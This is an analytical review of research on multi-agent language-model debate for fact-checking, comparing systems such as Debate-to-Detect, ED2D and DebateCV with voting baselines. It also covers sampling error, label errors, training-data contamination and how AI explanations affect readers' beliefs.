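The liquor claim lost on every count, and the verdict was right. But Debate-to-Detect has no search tool, so the interview and the alcohol figures came from GPT-4o's memory. The judges couldn't check whether the interview existed or contained what the team attributed to it, so a debater that invented a convincing source might have scored just as well.

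In the invented example, the team defending the item loses clearly on factuality but wins the debate by one point, because all five qualities count equally and it narrowly wins the other four. This is a strange way to decide whether something is true, since a false claim can have a clear and ethical defence. Requiring the winning team to also win on factuality would prevent this.

The scoring also always produces a winner, because neither seven points nor the total of 35 can be split evenly. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage because it prevents ambiguous outcomes. But it means that the system can't return "not enough evidence", even for an event that GPT-4o has no information about.

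### What the GPT-4o results show

The next table gives the accuracy of Debate-to-Detect, versions of it with one component removed, and simpler methods, all using GPT-4o. "Zero-shot" means the model labels the item without examples or instructions to reason. In plain debate, two debaters without special profiles argue for four rounds in front of a single judge.

| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
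|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Self-reflection | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| Plain debate | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| Full system | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Full system without profiles | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| Full system without separate stages | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Full system, scored on factuality only | 78.9% | 76.7% |

The full system beat the zero-shot model by 15 points on both datasets, but little of the gain came from having an opponent. On Weibo21, asking one model to reason step by step gained 7 points. Plain debate was only 0.7 points better than self-reflection, in which one model criticises and revises its own answer. The remaining 5 points came from the profiles, the stages and the panel of judges.

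Removing any of these three components lowered accuracy, and scoring on factuality alone lowered it most. That drop may mean the other four qualities are useful, but the factuality-only version also appears to have used one score instead of five, and combining several imperfect scores often helps regardless of what they measure. A panel of five judges who all scored factuality would show whether clarity and ethics add anything. The benefit of the profiles is also hard to interpret, because telling GPT-4o that it is a public health expert gives it no new facts, though it may affect which facts it recalls.

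Longer items seemed to need longer debates. The best number of rounds rose from four for items of up to 100 words to six for items of 300 to 400 words. Each length group had only 50 items, so this pattern could easily be noise.

To rule out memorised answers, Han and colleagues also tested the system on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The zero-shot model scored 74.5%, plain debate 78.7% and the full system 83.9%.

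This is good evidence that the system doesn't depend on having seen the items before. But it couldn't look up these events either, so it must have based its verdicts on general knowledge, plausibility and wording. General knowledge is a sound basis for rejecting a claim that liquor prevents infection, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular official resigned last week. We can't tell from a high average score how many verdicts were of each kind.

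### The judge matters most

Han and colleagues replaced the model in one stage at a time with a weaker or stronger one. Changing the model in the judging stage had the largest effect on the F1 score in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge lowered the score by 6.9 points, and GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0.

A developer with money for one better model should therefore probably use it as the judge. The result also suggests that the system's success may depend less on the debate than on the judge, since a stronger model may already have more information about the items. Testing GPT-4.1 alone on the same items would have helped show how much the debate contributed.

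Language models that judge arguments can favour the side that speaks first or has the more positive name. The researchers tested for this with 100 fake and 100 real items. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of the 200 verdicts, and renaming the teams from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine.

These numbers are small, and some of the changes may have had nothing to do with order or names. The debaters' answers are partly random, so repeating the same debate could also change a few verdicts. The experiment needed to repeat some debates unchanged for comparison.

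In every debate where the verdict changed, the score shifted by at most 5 points out of 35, so the original winner had no more than 22 points. A system could mark verdicts with 22 points or fewer as uncertain, or run those debates again. It would keep the liquor verdict, which had 25 points.

The study comes closest to testing consistency when it changes the speaking order. It doesn't compare verdicts on related claims, such as a claim and its negation, and Debate-to-Detect uses no evidence that a tester could remove or alter. We therefore can't tell from the higher accuracy whether debate fixes either of the failures described in the abstract.

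### Adding evidence to the debate

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, the successor to Debate-to-Detect, which does retrieve evidence. ED2D picks out up to five names or concepts from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. The debaters use the supporting and refuting passages in the free debate, and the neutral ones go to the judges.

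The researchers tested it on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes examined between January and June 2025. They also gave evidence to the simpler methods, which makes the comparison more informative. All the methods use GPT-4o. The table gives their accuracy.

| Method | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.7% | 68.0% |
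| Self-reflection | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Plain debate | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Debate-to-Detect / ED2D | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Giving the zero-shot model evidence added 9.4 points, and replacing it with a plain debate added 8.5. Doing both added only 10.7, so the two gains overlap heavily. When every method had evidence, plain debate scored 1.3 points higher than asking one model once, a difference of six claims.

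ED2D was still 7 points ahead of plain debate with evidence, so something in the larger system helps. It could be the stages, the profiles, the panel, or just the many extra model calls. A fair comparison would give a single model the same number of calls and take a vote among its answers.

Retrieval improved the full system by 3.8 points on Snopes25, 2.8 on FakeNewsDataset and 1.4 on Weibo21. These gains may be small because Wikipedia often has little on recent rumours. Searching for names and concepts is also likely to miss what a claim leaves out, such as the 2018 date in the supplement example.

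ED2D still has only two verdicts. It rejected 50 of the 196 true claims in Snopes25 and accepted 49 of the 252 false ones. The retrieved evidence may not have settled some of these claims, in which case neither verdict was suitable. ED2D's mistakes matter more because it publishes a persuasive debate with each verdict, and an experiment found that these debates could mislead readers.

One of the paper's examples shows how a debate can drift away from whether a claim is true. The claim was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air. The defending team cited scientific summaries from Wikipedia, and its opponents replied that there was little evidence of people catching diseases this way. The judges sided with the defenders, partly for their "appropriate reliance on the precautionary principle". That principle is a reason to close the lid when the facts are uncertain,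 but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

### Training the judge

Both of Han's systems instruct the judge only through prompts. DebateCV, the debate system in *Debating Truth*, uses a trained judge and gives it more verdicts to choose from. Two debaters receive the same evidence and argue opposite sides of the claim. After each round the judge summarises the arguments, and it ends the debate early if the debaters have stopped producing anything new. When the debate ends, the judge chooses between supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence.

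Without training, the judge too often gave the verdict "not enough evidence". With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the rate of wrong verdicts of this kind was 25.0%. The researchers suggest that the judge avoided contradicting either debater.

To train the judge, the researchers staged debates on 3,068 AVeriTeC claims with known verdicts. The untrained judge got 936 of them wrong. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote a new justification that led from the debate to the correct verdict. The researchers then trained the judge on these corrected cases and the ones it had originally got right.

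The table gives accuracy on 500 other AVeriTeC claims. HerO and InFact are earlier fact-checking systems that find the evidence here. HerO is also a baseline, with a single model trained on the same claims.

| Method | Evidence collected by people | Evidence found by HerO | Evidence found by InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 81.6% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| Debate, untrained GPT-4o judge | 78.8% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
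| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Debate, untrained Llama judge | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| HerO with trained Llama | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, trained Llama judge | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

With an untrained GPT-4o judge, debate made little difference to accuracy when a system had retrieved the evidence, and lowered it when people had collected the evidence. With an untrained Llama judge, debate lowered accuracy by about 9 or 10 points in every setting. Reading two opposed cases seems to have made it harder for the small model to judge the claim.

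Training more than reversed the loss. The fairest comparison is with HerO, which was trained on the same labelled claims but without debates. DebateCV scored 3 to 6 points higher, so debate seems to help here. The false "not enough evidence" rate fell to 0.4%, but a judge that almost never gave this verdict would also have a low rate.

The choice of debaters mattered far less than the choice of judge. With evidence found by HerO, accuracy was 72.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the debaters, 72.6% with Llama-3.1-8B and 71.8% with Qwen-2.5-7B. This agrees with the finding about the judge in Debate-to-Detect, although the two systems use different models and datasets.

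*The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by replacing the prompted judge with a separate neural network. In its system, TruEDebate, two teams debate in formal stages, including cross-examination, and a language model summarises the result. The network then represents the debate as a graph of roles and arguments and produces the verdict. TruEDebate outperformed traditional methods on one English and one Chinese dataset. The graph should make it possible to weigh a rebuttal in relation to the argument it answers. But a network that learns from labelled debates could also learn which style of arguing tends to accompany fake news, so it would need the same tests for superficial verification as any other classifier.

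### Giving the debaters different evidence

Debaters that rely on the same documents all lack any evidence those documents leave out. In Jeong and colleagues' Tool-MAD system, one debater searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. After each round, each debater can write a new search query based on its opponent's argument.

The system also scores every answer for faithfulness, meaning the share $F$ of its statements that the retrieved documents support:

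$$F = \frac{\text{statements supported by the documents}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

If an answer makes five statements and the documents support four, $F$ is 0.8. A second score measures whether the answer addresses the claim. The debate ends early only if both sides agree and both answers score high enough. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds, after which a judge receives the debate and the scores and chooses a verdict, which can be "not enough evidence."

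Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims from each of four datasets, including FEVER and AVeriTeC. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no evidence | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Plain debate, no evidence | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate with evidence retrieved once | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

Plain debate helped GPT-4o-mini but lowered Llama's accuracy by more than 12 points. Tool-MAD did best with both models. The differences between its versions suggest that the variety of sources mattered more than the argument. When both debaters used the same search tool, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 63%, about 8 points less than with two tools. Letting debaters rewrite their searches in response to each other added only about 1.4 points.

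The study did not test a single model that could search both the Wikipedia collection and the web. When a single model searched only the Wikipedia collection, it scored 44.0% with GPT-4o-mini, lower than without any search. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incomplete documents. A single model that could also search the web might close much of the gap.

The faithfulness score is useful because it penalises arguments that the documents don't support. The liquor debaters would have been unlikely to score highly with an interview that nobody had retrieved. However, the score measures agreement with the documents, not reliance on them, so a debater that states an answer from memory and then finds a document that agrees can still score 1.0.

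### Debating only when sources disagree

Most claims may not need a debate. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, have GPT-4o read up to ten articles about a health claim and start a debate only if the articles disagree. Each relevant article $a$ counts as $v_a = 1$ if it supports the claim and $v_a = -1$ if it refutes it. Its weight $w_a$, from 0 to 6, is the number of features of a scientific paper it contains, such as an experimental setup or a discussion of limitations. The agreement score is

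$$\sigma = \frac{\sum_a w_a v_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

If $\sigma$ is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, the system gives the verdict immediately. If three articles with weights of 6, 5 and 4 support a claim and one with a weight of 5 refutes it, $\sigma$ is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5, and the system starts a debate.

This settled between half and two-thirds of the claims without a debate. Debating the rest raised macro-F1 from 78.3 to 81.4 on TREC-Health and from 74.3 to 82.4 on HealthFC, but lowered it from 85.5 to 83.1 on SciFact. TREC-Health has only 113 claims and SciFact 188, and the researchers reported the best of three runs, so only the gain on the 327 HealthFC claims is large enough to take seriously.

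Some of the errors may occur because the system gives one debater supporting articles and the other an equal number of refuting ones. This misrepresents the evidence when most of the good articles are on one side. In the example above, each debater would get one article, so the judge wouldn't learn that three of the four supported the claim.

The weights also work poorly for some claims. A ministry web page has no experimental setup, findings or limitations, so the page with the 2018 date would probably get a weight of zero. The study would get a high weight, although it can't show why the ministry acted.

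*MRAFnd* (2026), a system for news items with images, saves effort in a similar way. Two analysts judge the item independently, each using findings that favour a different verdict, and the system calls in an arbiter only if they disagree.

### Combining debate with splitting and logic

Using different models as debaters could reduce shared blind spots. Lo, Shalin and colleagues do this in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (2026), after splitting the claim into sub-claims. Their system, CARP, links the sub-claims in a graph, plans the order in which to check them, and has a supporting and a refuting team assess each one. It improved accuracy on HoVer and FEVEROUS, especially for claims that take several steps to check. One weakness is that it classifies claims without conclusive support as refuted.

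*LoCal* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) targets logical errors more directly. One model instance splits the claim into statements to verify and questions to answer, and others work through them using retrieved evidence. One evaluator then checks whether the parts and their answers together are logically equivalent to the original claim. A second evaluator assumes the opposite verdict and checks whether the reasoning still holds. If either finds a problem, the system revises its work.

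The equivalence test should catch a split that drops the "so" from the supplement claim. The opposite-verdict test would catch reasoning too weak to decide whether a claim is true, such as "the study was small," which is compatible with either verdict.

LoCal outperformed every method it was compared with on two difficult datasets. Its evaluators look for specific faults that a debating opponent might miss, though it isn't a debate in the usual sense because no model defends a fixed side.

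Nearly all of these systems use models from 2024 or earlier. *VeRA* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.2, though on mathematics. The model judged 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, either alone or through a debate. When it judged alone, 55.1% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 92.5% with debate. Debate also reduced the average number of correct answers it rejected from 27.7 to 21.0.

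Debate can therefore still help a recent model, though it can take up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one. Mathematics may suit debate unusually well because an opponent can point to a wrong step and the judge can check it without looking anything up. To settle a dispute over when a ministry issued a recommendation, the judge needs a document.

### When some debaters have false information

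Retrieval can also bring false documents into a debate. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some debaters read and believe a misleading passage but none tries to deceive the others.

Three copies of a model discussed a question for up to five turns. The researchers gave none, one, two or all three copies a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable. They tested three models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions of common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment.

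The most important part of the design is the comparison with majority voting. For every debate, the researchers also had three copies of the model answer separately, with the same number reading the false passage, and took the majority answer. If one of three debaters is misinformed and the group still answers correctly, the other two may simply have outvoted it, so the comparison is needed to show whether the discussion contributed anything.

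A false passage about the question's subject lowered the accuracy of a model working alone by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages usually made little difference. Rewriting the false passage in another style, such as clickbait, rumour or propaganda, had only a modest effect on errors, so the errors came mostly from its content.

With one misinformed debater, debate was never significantly better than a vote among separate copies. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse because the misinformed debater sometimes persuaded the others. When no debater had false information, debate and voting were almost equally accurate.

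Discussion did help when most or all of the debaters were misinformed. It beat the separate vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS, though the results for Llama were mixed. When all three debaters had read the false passage, their accuracy after discussion was still 16 to 45 points below that of a single copy of the model that hadn't read it.

Misinformed debaters spread their answer mainly by disagreeing more often, which gave the others more chances to switch. When another debater disagreed with them, it adopted their answer no more often than it adopted a dissenting answer from a debater without the passage.

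Misinformed debaters also had more influence when they spoke last. Other debaters adopted a misinformed debater's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that debater spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This matters most in systems that take the last speaker's answer as the group's decision. With one misinformed debater, a vote at the end of the discussion was often safer.

Becker and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information may be unreliable. When all three debaters were misinformed, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When one debater was misinformed, it helped in fewer cases, by 6 to 10 points. It did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true or when there was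 no passage.

The other remedy was a verifier that listed unsupported statements before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the models. The researchers point out that the verifier ran after the debaters had stated their answers. A check during the discussion might work better, though they didn't test one.

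The warning is easy enough to add that it is worth trying in a fact-checking system, but it may not work as well there. The models could answer many of the questions in this study without the passage, so a debater that discounted the passage could still draw on its training. A debater checking recent news often can't do this, and the same warning could lead it to reject a genuine document in favour of outdated information from its training.

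## Checking whether a reported gain is real

On Weibo21, Debate-to-Detect was 15 points more accurate than a single GPT-4o answer, but it called GPT-4o at least 14 times for each item. Part of that gain may come from asking more often. Weak baselines, a favourable choice of test items, luck and memorised answers can also make a system look better than it is. Readers can often check for these problems using numbers in the paper.

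### Comparing a debate with a vote

The fair baseline for a debate is self-consistency, a vote among separate answers from the same model. Han and colleagues didn't compare either of their debate systems with this baseline.

Other researchers have made the comparison, mostly on exam-style questions. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small model and compared a vote on their first answers with the result after a debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 models with downloadable weights, comparing three debaters over three rounds with a vote of nine answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four debaters with a vote of 20 answers in *When Debate Helps*. *MADIAVE* (2025) allowed each method ten GPT-4o calls on a different task, inferring unstated product attributes.

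The table gives average accuracy in percent. For Choi and colleagues, the debate column shows the best of nine versions.

| Study and model | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | – | 74.8 | 71.6 |
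| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | – | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7 | 87.9 | 86.7 |

Debate beat a single answer in every row that has one, but it beat the vote in only three of the six.

Some of these averages depend heavily on one set of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without arithmetic, both score about 73%. For Qwen3-4B, most of the debate's lead comes from 60 questions about morality, where the debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without those questions, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The results for Llama and OLMo depend less on any one set.

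Methods that generate the same number of answers can also use different amounts of compute. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes because each debater had to read the others' answers. Choi and colleagues' vote used even less compute because it needed only the five opening answers, while two rounds of debate required ten more.

Whether debate seems to work can depend on what it is compared with. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons. But no debate method significantly beat a single model that reasoned step by step before answering in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.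 A vote among several such step-by-step answers usually did best.

Scoring choices can also change whether debate beats voting. When three models answer in free text, often no two answers match exactly, so there is no majority. In one test by Becker and colleagues, debate led voting by 11.2 points when they counted questions without a majority as wrong for voting, but trailed by 2.0 points when they used the first answer instead. Errors can also make debate look worse. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could read. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie.

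### Why voting may do most of the work

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate, in which a debater's belief behaves like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six red balls for the right answer and four blue ones for a wrong answer. The debater hears another debater's answer, which is right with the same 60% probability, and adds a ball of that colour. The expected share of red balls is then

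$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

which is what it was before. Hearing an answer can move the debater towards the truth or away from it, and on average the two effects cancel out. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale.

Majority voting can raise accuracy without any discussion. If five debaters choose between two answers and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Many debates end with a vote, so their scores can include this gain even if the discussion added nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy on hard questions, since the majority is right 32% of the time when each debater is right 40% of the time.

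Defenders of debate dispute the urn model's assumption that debaters count answers without judging the reasons for them. Zhao and colleagues gave models another debater's reasoning with the stated answers removed. In all four combinations of model and dataset, correct reasoning moved the models further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length did. The models were therefore responding to the content of the argument, which plays no part in a vote.

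Zhao and colleagues also work out when this should help. Let $V$ be the share of questions that the vote gets right, $H$ the share that it gets wrong although at least one debater had the right answer, and $N$ the share where nobody had it. If the debate rescues a fraction $r$ of the second group, finds the answer for a fraction $i$ of the third and spoils a fraction $d$ of the first, then

$$\text{gain over the vote} = Hr + Ni - Vd$$

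In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, let $V = 70$, $H = 20$ and $N = 10$. A debate that gets 8 of the 20 and 1 of the 10 right, but turns 7 of the 70 correct votes wrong, gains two claims over the vote. If it turned 10 wrong instead, it would lose one. Even a debate that often rescues a correct minority can therefore do worse than a vote, because there are usually many more correct votes for it to overturn.

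In Debate-to-Detect, one team always defends the right label, so whether the debate helps depends on the judges recognising which team is right. This fits the finding that the choice of model mattered most for the judge.

Another proposed way to make debate worthwhile is to use different models as debaters. When Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, their simplest debate method averaged 76.7% on the nine benchmarks, up from 74.3% when all the debaters were GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when all were Llama. But a single GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step averaged 77.0%, calculated from their tables, so the mixed debate didn't beat the better model. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate within 80 mixed teams with voting by the same models. Voting scored 89.4% and debate 88.4%.

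Debate may also make errors harder to notice. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found limited gains in accuracy from debate but more cases in which all the models agreed on a wrong answer. A system that treats unanimity as a sign of confidence should therefore check for it in the models' opening answers, before they have influenced one another.

### An equal-cost test on fact-checking

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the closest test on fact-checking, comparing a vote with a procedure they call a Tribunal. One model instance proposes quotations that support or refute the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to prove. A program derives the verdict from the quotations on which the auditor agrees, and abstains if there are none.

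All the methods used Qwen 3.5 9B and the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims.

| Method | Right verdicts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One answer, replaced whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did badly alone because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single answer got right. It did as well as the vote, at a similar cost, when it was used only for claims on which it reached a verdict. It also provides quotations that a person can check, but the researchers didn't assess whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

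This is good evidence against assuming that extra roles beat repetition, but it isn't a full test of debate, because the two proposing roles never reply to each other. The vote was also weak, since its five readings differed only in the order of the passages, and all five agreed on 200 of the claims. A vote among more varied answers might have gained more.

A larger model didn't help either. Qwen 3.5 27B got only 156 verdicts right when it answered alone, mainly because it abstained more. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off reasoning for all the models, so this may be weak evidence of how larger models perform in normal use. None of these comparisons tests a leading 2026 model on fact-checking.

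### Cheaper competitors

The original Debate-to-Detect paper compared the system only with other ways of prompting GPT-4o. The paper on its successor, ED2D, added BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) to the comparison, two small models fine-tuned to label items as real or fake. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate with evidence | 78.5 | 77.2 | 70.7 |
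| RoBERTa | 79.8 | 81.2 | 75.3 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| ED2D | 83.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |

RoBERTa beat every GPT-4o method except the two full debate systems, and on Snopes25 it beat one of those too. It runs once per item at a tiny fraction of the cost. On FakeNewsDataset, Debate-to-Detect's lead over RoBERTa is about four items out of 932.

Han and colleagues point out that classifiers like RoBERTa can't explain their verdicts. RoBERTa may also have learned the style of fake items instead of how to check claims, so its score isn't a reason to trust it. But a debate system that barely beats RoBERTa may not be checking much either. The paper doesn't state which claims RoBERTa was trained on for the Snopes25 test, so its score there is hard to interpret.

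Another simple baseline is a strong model with a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models on examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Adding nine worked examples improved every model but one, and OpenAI's o1 with examples scored highest. They suggest that examples are better than instructions at conveying how to treat borderline cases. Neither of Han's papers includes this baseline, although it needs only one model call per item.

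### Sampling error

ED2D's lead over RoBERTa on Snopes25 is 2.6 points, or about 12 of the 448 claims. Another 448 claims would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For ED2D it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.779 \times 0.221}{448}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 74.1% to 81.7%, and RoBERTa's 75.3% is inside it.

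That doesn't settle the matter, because the two systems should have judged the same claims. An easy claim that both get right tells us nothing about which is better. Only the claims on which exactly one system is right can separate them. Let $b$ be the number that only ED2D gets right and $c$ the number that only RoBERTa gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

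Both rows of the following table are invented. They have the same 12-claim lead.

| Only ED2D right | Only RoBERTa right | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 66 | 54 | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |

The lead is 2.7 standard errors in the first row, which would rarely happen by chance, and 1.1 in the second, which often would. Han and colleagues don't publish these counts, so we can't tell which row is closer to the actual counts. Anyone can run this test when a paper includes each system's verdict on each claim.

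Pavlíček and colleagues report that the vote of five was right on 17 claims that the single answer got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the single answer got right. This gives the vote a lead of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. Treating the two methods as if they had judged different claims would raise the standard error to 3.9, too large to distinguish the gain from zero. Their interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 6.7 points, so the gain could still be trivial.

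Some leads are large enough to distinguish from chance without a paired test. On Snopes25, for example, ED2D leads plain debate with evidence by 7.2 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors even if we ignore the pairing.

Sampling error covers only the choice of claims, not the randomness in a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues measured that randomness by running their main debate methods five times. They point out that the resulting intervals don't cover the choice of questions, so a careful study needs to measure both sources of variation.

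### Cleaned data and wrong labels

Before their main experiments, Han and colleagues removed the longest texts and the items too vague to check. This cut Weibo21 from 5,751 items to 4,834. Their appendix gives results for both versions of the dataset.

| Weibo21 | Full set | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o answer | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Debate-to-Detect | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Lead | 13.7 points | 15.1 points |

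Cleaning the dataset raised Debate-to-Detect's accuracy by 3.4 points but its lead by only 1.4, so cleaning explains little of the reported gain. It matters more for estimating how the system would perform on real posts, which include vague ones. The system's recall was 82.6% on the cleaned set but 72.2% on the full set, which means it missed a much larger share of the fake items.

If the system gave the shared items the same verdicts in both runs, it scored about 61% on the removed items. Many of the removed items cannot be verified, such as "The stock market is booming again", which is labelled FAKE but gives no date.

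Removing bad items is reasonable if the researchers set the rule for removal before they see any system's verdicts. Otherwise they may remove the items that their own system gets wrong. Publishing results with and without the removed items, as Han and colleagues did, lets readers see how the removal changed the results.

Clear items can have wrong labels too. Seo and colleagues looked for them in 1,749 examples, after discarding statements that nobody could verify. Four language models judged each example, and whenever a verdict differed from the official label, three further checks by language models tested the reasoning. People then read the 344 examples that still looked suspicious and found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the whole set) and another 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%).

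In one ambiguous example, the verdict depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document doesn't explain. A verifier that uses this outside knowledge will find the statement supported, and an annotator unfamiliar with the nickname may reasonably disagree.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, the specialised verifier, fell from second place to fifth of nine. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. A developer choosing between the two for accuracy would have picked MiniCheck based on the original labels, even though o1 scores higher on the corrected data.

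The correction may somewhat favour large language models. People reread an example only if at least one of the four models disagreed with its label, so the correction missed errors that all four models shared with the annotators. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgments.

Labels also depend on the annotators' standard of proof, and a model may apply a different one. One AVeriTeC claim names two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the crime and the sentence but doesn't name the men. The annotators accepted this as support, and so did Qwen 3.5 9B. The 27B model abstained because nothing connected the names to the event. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so abstaining was defensible, but it counted as an error.

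### Claims newer than the model

A model may have seen a test claim and a fact-checker's verdict on it during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it may not raise every method's score equally. A long debate gives a model more chances to recall a published verdict than a one-word answer does, so the gap between two methods' scores can also be misleading.

The simplest safeguard against memorisation is to test on claims published after the model's training cutoff. Han and colleagues did this with 596 items from a Chinese rumour-refuting site, which date from early 2025, after the June 2024 cutoff the paper gives for GPT-4o. Memorised copies of the items therefore can't explain Debate-to-Detect's 5.2-point lead over plain debate. The lead probably isn't luck either, since it is about 2.3 standard errors when the two methods' results are treated as independent.

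Other kinds of memorisation are harder to rule out. The researchers looked for word-for-word copies of the fake items in earlier sources and found none, but rumours often return reworded. A model trained on an old rumour about a miracle cure could recognise this year's version without checking it.

A test like this stops being valid once models have been trained on its items. The 596 items are new to a model whose training ended in June 2024, but the training data of a 2026 model may include all of them and the site's verdicts. The same is true of Snopes25, whose claims date from the first half of 2025. Running Debate-to-Detect on either set with a current model would no longer rule out memorised answers. Web search can give even an older model the answer if it finds the published fact-check.

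Researchers therefore need to keep collecting claims and to report the exact version and training cutoff of every model they test. They can then plot accuracy by month. A drop just after the cutoff suggests the model was relying on memory, although the newer claims may be harder. Testing an older model on the same months helps separate the two explanations. If the older model's accuracy drops after its own, earlier cutoff but not after the newer model's cutoff, harder claims are unlikely to be the cause.

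## Showing verdicts and explanations to people

A wrong verdict counts as one error in a benchmark, but thousands of people may read it on a public website. The harm it does depends partly on what appears beside it.

Suppose a system wrongly labels the supplement claim "supported". Someone who sees only the label has no reason to believe it except trust in the system. If the system also gives the claim's two true facts (the study's finding and the ministry's recommendation) as its reasons, a careful reader who looks them up will find them correct and may become more confident in the false claim.

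### Wrong labels with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more a wrong label changes people's beliefs when it comes with an explanation. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a label, and the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

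| | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The label caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased that harm by more than 40%. Among people who read a misleading explanation, those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines slightly more than others did.

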